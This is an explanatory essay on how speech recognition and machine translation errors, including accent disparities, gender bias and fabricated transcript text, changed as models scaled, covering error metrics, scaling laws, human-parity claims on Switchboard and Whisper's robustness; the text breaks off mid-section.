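# Which failures of speech recognition and translation systems shrank with scale, and which persisted

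## How speech and translation systems grew and how their failures are measured

Automatic speech recognition turns spoken language into written text, and machine translation turns text or speech in one language into text in another. Engineers have worked on both since the middle of the twentieth century. For about the past fifteen years, much of the progress has come from scale, meaning more training data, more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more computation for training. Early systems made many errors on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents, and did not cover most languages. Neural systems brought a further failure, fluent text with no basis in the recording or the source sentence. Researchers counted errors throughout the long growth of both fields, so this history can help test the common claim that such flaws in AI go away as models grow.

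### From sound statistics to language models

The first speech recognisers, in the early 1950s, handled only digits or a few scripted words (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Omnilingual ASR*). The statistical systems that followed were built around a hidden Markov model, which computes the probability of the next sound from statistics of transcribed speech (*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, 2025). A separate language model scored candidate word sequences, usually by estimating the probability of each word from the few words before it. Translation also went through a statistical stage, in which phrase-based systems split the source sentence into short phrases, looked up translations for them in a table extracted from large collections of human translations, and searched for the combination and order with the best overall score.

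Around 2010, neural networks began to replace parts of the speech recognition pipeline. In the "hybrid" recognisers of those years, a network served as the acoustic model, which relates sound to units of speech, while the rest of the pipeline stayed the same. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, attributes the decade's gains to larger transcribed data sets, faster graphics processors and better algorithms. Only the first two are matters of scale, and it has been difficult since the earliest neural systems to work out which of the three fixed a given failure.

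End-to-end models then replaced the pipeline with a single network that maps audio to text. Baidu's system, described in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), is a well-documented example. The English version used 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, up from a little over 7,000 for its predecessor, and cut errors by up to 43%. The networks in one comparison had 38 million parameters each. Training a full model would have taken three to six weeks on a single graphics processor, but the team reduced this to three to five days by using 8 or 16 together.

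Translation switched to neural networks at about the same time. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) identifies three steps. The first was sequence-to-sequence learning in 2014, in which one network encodes the source and another writes the output. Attention followed in 2015 and let the second network use different parts of the source at each step. The third was the Transformer in 2017, which is built on attention and suits very large models because it processes a whole sequence in parallel. Speech researchers soon adopted the Transformer too.

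By then the bottleneck was human transcription. A typical academic data set held about 1,000 transcribed hours. Some systems avoided the need for transcripts by learning from audio alone, and by 2021 one had used a million hours. OpenAI instead used transcripts already online to train Whisper, the model studied in much of the later evidence. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, of very mixed quality, and trained models of up to 1.55 billion parameters on it.

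The newest recognisers attach an audio encoder to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on huge amounts of text. Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes two of them, built on language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Their encoders learned from about 40 million hours of speech, more than three thousand times what Deep Speech 2 had for English a decade earlier, although other recognisers supplied the transcripts. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (September 2026), from another Alibaba team, also reports training on tens of millions of hours. Meta's Omnilingual ASR focused on adding languages instead. Its encoders have between 300 million and 7 billion parameters and learned from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio. The recognisers built on them then used 120,710 hours of transcribed audio to cover more than 1,600 languages.

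### Three designs

The studies that compare architectures mostly compare three, and what separates them is how each produces its text.

A CTC model (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification) has no component that composes text. At each small step through the audio, the network gives a probability to every character and to a special "blank". A fixed rule then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so that "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". What the network computes is

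p(character at step t | audio)

and nothing it has already output enters the calculation. Developers can add a separate language model afterwards to choose among candidate transcripts, as Amodei and colleagues did, but the recogniser works without one.

An encoder-decoder model such as Whisper first turns the audio into a series of vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends both on those vectors and on the text so far:

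p(next piece | audio, text already written)

The decoder learns from its training transcripts which words tend to follow which. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) call this an implicit language model. It helps when the audio leaves a word uncertain, but it also lets the decoder continue with words that nobody spoke. Neural translation systems generally have the same structure, but take a source sentence instead of audio.

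In the third design, the decoder is an LLM, and a small adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that the LLM can take as input. The formula does not change. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary Transformer decoders and LLM decoders share the same underlying architecture, but an LLM decoder has been trained on large text collections and can work as a language model on its own. It has therefore learned patterns of language from far more text than any set of transcripts contains.

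Papers do not always label these designs the same way. Keren and colleagues call one branch of their system "LLM-ASR" because its decoder is the type used in LLMs, but Srivastav and colleagues list it with the ordinary Transformer decoders. The system still allows a useful comparison of designs because its CTC and decoder versions use the same family of encoders. On recordings in five European languages, the 7-billion-parameter CTC version got 5.84% of words wrong, while the decoder version got 4.39% wrong but ran at about a seventh of the speed. Some systems combine the two designs, such as Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, which runs a CTC component first and passes the draft transcript to its LLM decoder.

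All three designs are still in use. The leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues, hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covered 86 systems in March 2026. Among the open ones, 32 used ordinary Transformer decoders, 26 used CTC and 12 used LLM decoders. Most of the others used transducers, a fast relative of CTC. Cohere Labs Transcribe, which has an ordinary Transformer decoder, ranked first on short English recordings with an average error rate of 5.42%, and the best LLM decoder followed at 5.52%. The best CTC model ranked 34th at 7.40%, but it was slightly more accurate than Whisper's large-v3 (7.44%) and ran nearly nineteen times as fast.

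### Error rates, gaps and ratios

Those percentages are word error rates (WER). To compute one, software aligns the system's transcript with a human reference in whatever way needs the fewest edits, and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "the ferry leaves port at nine" and the transcript reads "the fairy leaves at nine today", the system has substituted "fairy" for "ferry", deleted "port" and inserted "today". Three errors against six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. The rate has no upper limit, because insertions can outnumber the words spoken. If the speaker says only "thank you" and the transcript reads "thank you very much for watching", the four extra words give a WER of 200%.

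Word error rate (WER) counts a stray "the" as much as an invented drug name, so a system can have an excellent WER and still occasionally fabricate a whole passage. Researchers who study fabrication therefore tend to report insertions separately.

WER also depends on how the transcripts are formatted. Unless researchers standardise both texts first, "10" for "ten" counts as an error. Radford and colleagues found that their standardising software lowered WER by up to half on several data sets, usually because of a quirk such as a reference transcript that put spaces inside contractions. They also warned that they might have fitted the software to Whisper's transcription style. Srivastav and colleagues standardised every system's output in much the same way, removing punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um". Small differences between WERs from separate papers are not very reliable, because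 each paper uses its own procedure. For Chinese, researchers usually count errors in characters instead of words.

A sentence can have many correct translations. The usual automatic score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences (up to four words long) a system's output shares with human reference translations, and penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A good translation can score lower because it uses different words from the references.

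An average error rate over all speakers can hide large differences between groups. Two common measures of these differences are the absolute gap, which is one group's error rate minus another's in percentage points, and the error ratio, which is the worst-served group's rate divided by the best-served group's. The two can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for group A and 20% for group B, and a larger successor gets 2% wrong for A and 6% for B. The gap falls from 10 points to 4 because B's error rate drops by 14 points and A's by only 8, but the ratio rises from 2 to 3. The ratio rises whenever the best-served group's error rate falls by the larger proportion, and here A's falls by 80% and B's by 70%.

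Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on American speakers who all read from the same set of prompts. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest word error rate (WER) of the nine for Black speakers, 8.45%, but its WER for White speakers was 2.79%, so the ratio between the two was about 3. An older CTC model had a ratio of only 1.58, but its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%. Ginjala and colleagues prefer the ratio for measuring fairness because it does not depend on the overall level of error, but they advise practitioners to report each group's WER beside it. That advice seems right, because the ratio shows which group got the larger share of the improvement, but a person who wants a usable transcript needs a low error rate.

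A failure has *closed*, wholly or in part, if its rate fell by more than the measurement's margin of error as systems grew. It stayed *flat* if any change was within that margin, and it *widened* if the rate rose by more than that margin. When we apply these terms to a difference between groups of speakers, we also need to name the measure, because the difference in the invented example closed in points but widened as a ratio.

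### Controlled experiments and successive releases

The clearest evidence of what made a failure disappear comes from experiments that train one design several times and vary one factor. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a Whisper-style model at seven sizes, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, with otherwise identical settings, and varied the data in a separate series.

Radford and colleagues similarly varied the amount of data, training the medium-sized Whisper model on random fractions of the full collection while holding its parameter count fixed.

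| Hours of training audio | English WER | Multilingual WER | BLEU, translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% | 0.2 |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% | 7.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% | 19.2 |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% | 24.8 |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and lowered the English error rate by one point and the multilingual rate by about seven. Nothing else about the design changed, so it is fair to credit the added data with the improvement. But Radford and colleagues could not tell whether gains slowed because more data would help little or because the model was too small and trained too briefly to use it. Experiments on model size have a different limitation. A model with more parameters also needs more computation for every hour of audio, so the two usually rise together and their effects are hard to separate.

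Most of what is known about current systems comes from comparing one release with the next, or one company's model with another's, and these models differ in many ways at once. Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, the successor to Fun-ASR, keeps the architecture of the old audio encoder but replaces the 7-billion-parameter decoder with a "mixture of experts", a network that activates only part of itself for each piece of text. It is also trained in five stages, ending with reinforcement learning, and has new functions such as removing a speaker's hesitations. If it makes fewer errors of some kind than Fun-ASR did, the comparison can't show how much of the gain is due to scale.

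Comparisons between designs often use models that were also trained on different data. The CTC model in the study by Ginjala and colleagues had its final training on 960 hours of audiobooks, while the Whisper models it was compared with were trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio from across the internet. Part of the difference in their results must come from the data. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but they are expensive, so they are few and tend to use simpler or weaker models than the ones people rely on.

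### Whisper's sizes and versions

A study of Whisper can provide either kind of evidence, depending on which versions it uses. OpenAI first released five sizes and later added three more versions. The dates below, and the parameter count for turbo, come from Mintlify's *model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation.

| Version | Released | Parameters | Training audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | September 2022 | 39 million | 680,000 hours |
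| base | September 2022 | 74 million | 680,000 hours |
| small | September 2022 | 244 million | 680,000 hours |
| medium | September 2022 | 769 million | 680,000 hours |
| large | September 2022 | 1,550 million | 680,000 hours |
| large-v2 | December 2022 | 1,550 million | 680,000 hours, with longer training |
| large-v3 | November 2023 | 1,550 million | 5 million hours |
| large-v3-turbo | September 2024 | 798 million | cut down from large-v3 |

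Of the 680,000 hours, about 438,000 are English speech with English transcripts. Another 117,000 hours cover 96 other languages, and 125,000 pair foreign speech with English text, which is how Whisper learned to translate. The multilingual models from tiny to the first large share this data and one basic architecture, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of parameter count, although computation also rises with size. The four smaller sizes also exist in English-only versions. Large-v2 doesn't fit this comparison because OpenAI trained it for 2.5 times as many passes over the data and added techniques against overfitting. Most of the results for "large" in the paper by Radford and colleagues are for large-v2.

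The change at large-v3 was much bigger. Hugging Face's *whisper-large-v3* model card, which repeats parts of OpenAI's original card, lists 1 million hours of training audio with transcripts of uneven quality and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed, so large-v2 produced four fifths of the labels. For the first models, by contrast, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wrote filters to find and remove machine-made transcripts, citing evidence that mixing them with human ones can harm translation systems. Large-v3 also takes audio input split into 128 frequency bands, up from 80 in earlier versions. The card reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. The two versions have the same number of parameters, so model size can't explain the gain.

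According to Hugging Face's *whisper large v3 turbo* card, turbo is large-v3 with the decoder cut from 32 layers to 4 and some further training, so it can't usefully be ranked between small and large by parameter count.

Studies often compare small, medium and large-v3 and attribute the differences to size. Ginjala and colleagues do this, and they report 680,000 hours of training data for all three, which is wrong for large-v3. A difference between small and medium is reasonable evidence about the effect of parameter count, but a difference between medium and large-v3 could equally come from seven times as much audio, the machine-made transcripts or the new input format. The comparison can't separate these causes.

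## Three views of what growth does to failures

Few experiments isolate the effect of scale, so researchers who have seen the same error rates can still disagree about what a larger model will get right. Some expect growth to remove most failures in time. Others expect a larger system to keep any imbalances in its training data and tests. A middle view is that the effect of growth depends on the failure, because growth mainly reduces errors that training penalises and that the data cover.

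### Growth removes failures

This view goes back to IBM, which set up a Continuous Speech Recognition group in 1972. Other American teams were then trying to give computers explicit rules about sounds, words and grammar, but the IBM group came to estimate probabilities from recordings and text. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science sums up the group's mandate as "There's no data like more data". *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes the saying to Robert Mercer, a physicist in the group.

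Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group in its first summer, described its methods in an award lecture, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). The group's language model used the two preceding words, and its estimates started from counts in a body of text:

f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

Here C is the number of times a sequence of words occurs in the text. If "ferry leaves port" never occurs, its count is zero, and a recogniser that relied on these frequencies alone would always get the phrase wrong. With more text, fewer sequences have a count of zero.

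The general argument for growth is that a system does worst on inputs unlike its training data, so those inputs have the most error left to remove, and adding data is likely to bring in some of them. By this reasoning, a speaker with a rare accent has more to gain from growth than a newsreader does. Chen and colleagues make a related claim about parameters, that larger speech models can mitigate bias.

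In 1987 the IBM group commissioned a large collection of English sentences with their grammar marked up. Jelinek recalls wanting quantity above all, "possibly at some expense of quality". The group wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to do the marking, and expected their inaccuracies to cancel out. Random mistakes do tend to cancel in a statistical estimate, but if most transcribers mishear the same dialect in the same way, adding more of their transcripts only repeats the mistake.

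Jelinek is better known for joking that the group's speech recogniser got better with every linguist he fired. The wording varies, and the version from a 1988 workshop on evaluating language systems is "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". In 2004 Jelinek admitted to having said something of the kind, after long hoping that the story was apocryphal. In Jelinek's 2009 account, nobody was fired. IBM's management had lent the group three linguists, who later went back to their original department. The group's members felt sure that a grammatical model would beat their word counts, and they hoped that knowing the parts of speech of the preceding words would help, but it did not. The joke is better evidence for the growth view if we read it as the experience of people who tried to add linguistic knowledge and got little from it.

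Church and Mercer (1993) wrote that the speech community had reached a consensus in favour of empirical methods. Church later had second thoughts, and in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) he described a field that swings between empiricism and rationalism (roughly, learning from data and reasoning from theory) every couple of decades. He asked whether the field would return to rationalism in the 2010s, but researchers turned instead to neural networks and far larger data sets.

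Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, turned this history into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which always helps in the short term but later stops helping and can even hold back progress. Breakthroughs come instead from search and learning, general methods that improve as computation grows, and the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. His examples are chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, beat those using knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning then went further in the same direction, with less human knowledge,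 more computation and huge training sets.

If Sutton is right, a developer who spends a year on a special component for Scottish vowels is probably wasting the year, because a larger general model will overtake it. The history supports this strong claim fairly well. Jelinek agrees that the best recogniser from the DARPA project was Dragon, which Jim and Janet Baker built with hidden Markov models, though he was not a neutral judge, since he had led a group that used the same method and later hired both Bakers. The method also took longer to prevail than a single competition suggests. Green (2026), in *Xiaochang Li, Divination Engines*, a review of Li's history of language technology, describes knowledge-based methods as gaining prominence through the same project, while IBM worked in relative isolation.

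A larger problem is that this history is about overall accuracy, and Sutton does not discuss bias or fabrication. IBM's early tests used native speakers of American English reading aloud in a sound-proofed room, and the group trained its 1980s dictation system separately for each reader. Such successes are little evidence of how well a single recogniser works for different speakers. The idea that growth will also fix bias and fabrication extends Sutton's argument and needs its own evidence.

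Baidu's researchers provided the best measurements of what growth does to error. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, drew random samples from a training set, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that worked best with each sample. They then tested all the models on the same held-out data. Once there was enough data to learn from, the error followed a power law:

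ε(m) = α · m^β

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. For speech they used samples of Deep Speech 2's English training set and two designs, the CTC model from that system and a model with a decoder. Both had a β of about −0.30, which means that ten times the data halves the error rate (measured in characters). For translation from German to English, β was only about −0.13. At that rate ten times the data removes about a quarter of the errors, and halving them takes roughly 225 times as much.

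Data and parameters had to grow together for models to keep improving. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper.

These results let a team forecast its average error rate before paying for the data, but that average can fall steadily while one group of speakers gains nothing. Suppose 99% of the speech in a test comes from speakers whose error rate drops from 10% to 5%, and the other 1% from speakers who stay at 40%. The average falls from 10.3% to 5.35%, close to the 5.15% it would reach if everyone's errors had halved. Random sampling also kept the mix of speakers about the same at every size, so ten times the data meant roughly ten times as much of every accent in the collection. Outside an experiment, the extra hours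 come from wherever recordings are easy to get, so the mix may change.

### Growth reproduces the data and the tests

Metzger and colleagues concede that optimism about scale is "not entirely unfounded", because larger models trained on more data have done well on standard benchmarks, the shared test sets developers use to compare systems. But they object that data sets grow in the ways their makers count, such as hours, languages and tasks, and that this growth need not bring in more minority accents.

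Adding languages, for example, does not necessarily add accents. FLEURS, a test set covering 102 languages, used "native" speakers of each, and Metzger and colleagues found that its English was mainstream American. VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, does include English in 15 European accents, but they make up 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours. Metzger and colleagues complain that data collectors use scale as a stand-in for diversity, citing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Emily Bender and colleagues asked in 2021 whether language models can be too big. Bender and colleagues were writing about text. Some groups write much more of the internet than others, so a bigger collection of it can have the same imbalance as a smaller one.

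In this argument, the tests matter as much as the training data. Nina Markl of the University of Essex, who co-wrote *Connecting the Dots*, had argued earlier that prestige varieties of a language tend to benefit where there is no official language policy. No regulator or publisher tells developers of speech recognisers which benchmarks to use, but the developers' habits amount to a policy about whose English counts. As evidence, Metzger and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten families of recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. The reports contained 61 evaluations on English test sets, 12 of which explicitly covered a range of accents. Seven of those 12 were for Whisper and NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen. Every report included mainstream American English, but four had no evaluation that explicitly covered a range of accents.

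Suppose a team's main aim is to add a thousand languages. It will rerun the standard benchmarks to make sure that nothing important got worse. The team will notice if the new model does badly on mainstream American English and can fix it before release, but nobody will notice if it does badly on Korean-accented English. Metzger and colleagues therefore predicted larger setbacks between releases for minority accents, and their tests of 16 systems mostly confirmed this.

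Even an average over a more varied test set can hide such a setback. Meta's developers evaluated MMS, a recogniser for more than a thousand languages, on all of Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings in many languages. Minority accents are a small part of the English recordings and a much smaller part of the whole collection, so the overall error rate would barely change if the system got better or worse at them. Green reports a related worry from Li's history, that the shared competitions DARPA introduced into language research favoured systems that were easy to test, and so researchers risked mistaking better test scores for progress.

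Allison Koenecke of Cornell Tech, the first author of a 2020 study of racial disparities in speech recognition, made a milder claim in November 2025, in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*: "Just collecting more data won't solve all problems." She called for new architectures, continual testing across dialects and accents, and teams that understand the risks. Developers told Axios that they were expanding their data sets and testing for accents, and OpenAI, Amazon and Google had started projects to collect more diverse speech. In doing so they conceded much of her point, since a company that expected ordinary growth to close the gap would have less reason to seek out particular speakers instead of collecting whatever speech was available.

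The count of benchmarks is good evidence about developers' incentives but weaker evidence about the models. Companies can run tests they don't report. A model may also improve on accents nobody tested because it gets better at recognising speech in general. And if a data set grows tenfold while a rare accent keeps the same small share of it, the model gets ten times as many hours of that accent. Only error rates for the neglected groups, measured across many releases, can show how much these possibilities matter.

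### It depends on the failure

The intermediate position has no slogan to match Mercer's, but it follows quite naturally from how these systems learn. In training, a typical recogniser with a decoder adjusts its parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(correct next piece | audio, correct text so far)

The training loss is a sum over every piece of every training transcript, and it is low when the model gives high probability to what the human transcriber wrote. More data, parameters and computation all help lower the loss on recordings like those in the training set. An error that adds a lot to the loss, such as misrecognizing common words over background noise, should therefore become rarer with scale, as long as the training data include noisy recordings.

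Other errors add very little to the loss. If a language makes up one ten-thousandth of the training text, it contributes only about that share of the terms, so a model can achieve an excellent average while handling that language badly. The loss may also be a poor guide to fabrication. The formula conditions on the correct text so far, so in this kind of training the decoder always continues from the human transcript. It gets no direct practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it must do in use.

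Sometimes minimizing the loss even leads to the error. For example, a Finnish sentence about a doctor may use a pronoun that does not indicate gender. If 80% of the human translations of such sentences in the training data use "he", the loss is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 80%. If the system then outputs the most likely word, it will write "he" every time. A larger data set with the same imbalance would just make the estimate of 80% more precise.

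Chen and colleagues were optimistic about bias, but they also found limits of this sort. As they increased the number of parameters, speech translation into English got much better for four of the five source languages they plotted. The scores for Japanese hardly rose, and the training data contained only one hour of Japanese speech paired with English text. They concluded that more parameters cannot make up for too little data to learn the task.

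Their experiments on data had a similar result. With the model fixed at 1 billion parameters, recognition of Korean, Polish and Dutch hardly improved as total training audio grew from roughly 22,000 to 180,000 hours. It improved a lot when the team added another 180,000 hours from a different source. This increased both the quantity and the variety of the data, but three earlier doublings of quantity alone had done little, so the variety probably made the difference.

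Hestness and colleagues also expected their curves to flatten eventually. They thought most real tasks have a minimum error that growth cannot remove, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and some examples are mislabeled. None of the real tasks they tested had reached that minimum.

The "it depends" view can explain any result after the fact, because its defenders can say that the data must have covered the failures that shrank and not the ones that persisted. It is useful only if it also predicts results in advance, which it does in some cases. Errors on noisy recordings should shrink, as should errors on rare languages if the model has more than a few hours of data for each. Gender stereotypes should persist unless someone changes the data, the objective or the way the system chooses its output. The prediction for fabrication is less clear, because it depends on how often the training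 data include the kinds of recording that trigger it.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about measurement. Suppose two groups of speakers have error rates of 10% and 30%, and both rates follow Baidu's curve for speech. Ten times the data cuts them to 5% and 15%, which halves the absolute gap but leaves the error ratio at 3. If instead 3 percentage points of each group's errors come from audio that no system could make out, and growth halves the rest, the rates become 6.5% and 16.5% and the ratio drops to about 2.5. An optimist and a critic can therefore both find support in the same figures unless they first agree on a measure.

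They also disagree about inputs that are scarce in the data. Here the optimist is right only if a model can apply what it learned from common speech to rare speech. The cleanest test keeps the data for the rare group fixed and enlarges the model or the rest of the data. Researchers can do this for languages, because collections record the language of each hour of speech. It is harder for accents, because many collections contain little information about the speakers.

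Training and testing penalise some errors only lightly. Word error rate (WER) counts one error whether a recogniser omits an unclear word or guesses it wrongly, and none if it guesses correctly, so a recogniser that always guesses will score at least as well as one that leaves blanks. For someone reading a medical transcript, a blank is much safer than a guess. A more accurate model has less need to guess, as optimists can point out, but greater accuracy doesn't imply that it will leave a blank when it can't recognise a word. This would matter on recordings that remain unintelligible to any system.

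A failure can shrink because of better methods as well as more data. More text gave Jelinek's group fewer zero counts for three-word sequences. The group also reduced the same error by blending the three-word frequencies with frequencies for pairs and single words, so that a sequence missing from the text could still get some probability.

The curves of Hestness and colleagues allow a rough comparison between design improvements and more data. In speech, a design improvement that removes a fifth of the errors helps about as much as doubling the data. In translation, where the curve is flatter, the same reduction takes nearly six times the data. Sutton would reply that this kind of advantage is temporary if the design relies on built-in human knowledge. But the curves do not show design improvements fading as data grow, at least over the range Baidu tested. Deliberately collecting speech from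 a neglected group is harder to classify, because it adds data and is also a targeted fix.

The last dispute is whether any of this applies to the alignment of general AI models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their users and developers intend. Sutton applies the bitter lesson to AI as a whole, and a reader who accepts it might expect dishonesty to fade with scale as mishearing did. But in speech recognition, someone can listen to a recording and write down the correct transcript, and the training loss can then penalise every departure from it. For honesty there is often no such reference, and a model's trainers may not know the right answer themselves.

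## Noise, unfamiliar recordings and rare languages

Among the failures of speech recognition, plain mishearing has fallen the furthest, and the longest record of its decline comes from telephone conversations.

### Telephone calls and human parity

Switchboard, released in the 1990s, is a collection of phone calls between strangers on a set topic. Callers hesitate and correct themselves, which made the calls much harder for early recognisers than read speech. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996, the recognisers of the time got more than 45% of words wrong on Switchboard but less than 5% on read speech. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) list later milestones, with error rates of 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% for their own system. The test calls changed over the years, so the early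 figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones.

IBM's 2015 system was trained on about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls. Its developers expected machines to match human accuracy within a decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data. In 2016, Microsoft announced that its system had matched human accuracy with about the same 2,000 hours.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported a word error rate (WER) of 5.8% from a combination of several neural models. Their tests of individual components roughly separate the effect of more audio from that of better language models. Training one acoustic model on 2,000 hours of audio instead of 300 lowered its WER from 7.7% to 6.6%. With the full 2,000 hours, adding neural language models to the older word-count model lowered WER from 8.6% to 6.6%.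 The neural language models therefore reduced WER more than the nearly sevenfold increase in audio did. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the extra audio helped more, lowering WER by 4.5 points compared with 2.3 for the neural language models.

For years, researchers had quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard, but that figure came from a "personal communication". To get a better estimate, the Microsoft team added the test calls to a weekly batch of work for a transcription company, without mentioning that they were test calls. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result.

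Researchers at IBM doubted that this was the best people could do. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three transcribers with good records work on the same calls. The transcribers listened to the audio three or four times, and a fourth person checked their work.

| Transcriber | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
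| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best of IBM's three transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The IBM team concluded that human parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also pointed out that the training data included speech from 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

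In August 2017 Microsoft's next system, using the same training data as the year before, reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard, equal to IBM's best transcriber. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) replied to IBM that human performance falls within a range that depends on effort. That is a fair answer for Switchboard, but on CallHome IBM's system still made about 50% more errors than a careful person.

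The reference transcripts also contained errors. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct them and rejoined the contractions, which a script had split into separate words. These corrections reduced the word error rate of a later IBM research system from 4.39% to 2.72%, so more than a third of its apparent errors came from the reference transcripts. After further changes to the scoring, its error rate was 2.3%, while the two most accurate paid human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. The IBM system had an advantage because it received the calls already cut into utterances and its training data included most of the speakers. Microsoft's commercial recogniser, working from whole recordings, scored 4.5%, between the two human services, so the gap between machines and professional transcribers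 has closed on calls of this kind.

People and machines still made somewhat different mistakes. In the 2016 comparison, the human transcribers left out more words than the system but wrote fewer incorrect words. Xiong and colleagues suggested that people may prefer to omit words they are unsure of, or may have been working fast.

### Recordings unlike the training data

A recogniser that does well on familiar phone calls may do badly on a podcast or a meeting. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Radford and colleagues designed a test for it. They took two models with the same WER, 2.7%, on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. One was a version of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from untranscribed audio first, with final training on LibriSpeech itself. The other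 was Whisper large-v2, which had not used LibriSpeech's training set. They then ran both on 13 other English test sets, including these:

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading aloud) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
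| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| AMI meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of all 13 other sets | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper's advantage was smallest on the harder LibriSpeech recordings, which were closest to wav2vec's training data. Averaged over the 13 sets, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors than wav2vec. The main reason is probably its 680,000 hours of training audio, although the test cannot separate the effect of the audio's quantity from that of its variety. Parameter count can't be the main reason, because even the smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters and a WER of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other sets. Radford and colleagues suspected that Whisper's decoder, which has learned a lot about English, also helped.

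A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has usually had no practice on it, while a model trained on it has learned from hundreds of hours of similar recordings. By 2021 the best WER on clean LibriSpeech was 1.4%, far below the human rate of 5.8% that Baidu had measured. Yet on three other test sets, LibriSpeech-trained models made about twice as many errors as the one human listener in the comparison. The best Whisper models roughly matched that listener. In a separate trial on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human transcription services beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. This is better evidence of parity than the Switchboard results, because neither Whisper nor the transcribers had trained for the test.

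Despite its more general training, Whisper had a far higher word error rate on the Switchboard phone calls than Microsoft's 2017 system, at 13.8% compared with 5.1%. Microsoft's system had trained on a tiny fraction of the audio, but on similar calls. The scoring rules also differed.

Radford and colleagues added noise to clean LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models. Many of the others were more accurate when the noise was faint. All the models got worse as the noise grew louder, but Whisper got worse more slowly, and it was the most accurate once pub noise had more than a tenth of the power of the speech.

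### How fast error falls with model size

Whisper's test compares two finished systems. To predict what a larger model would do, researchers fit a curve to a series of models that differ only in size. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of power law that Baidu had found for data:

WER = β · N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, β is the constant and α is the negative exponent, so the Greek letters have swapped roles. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|α|) times as many parameters.

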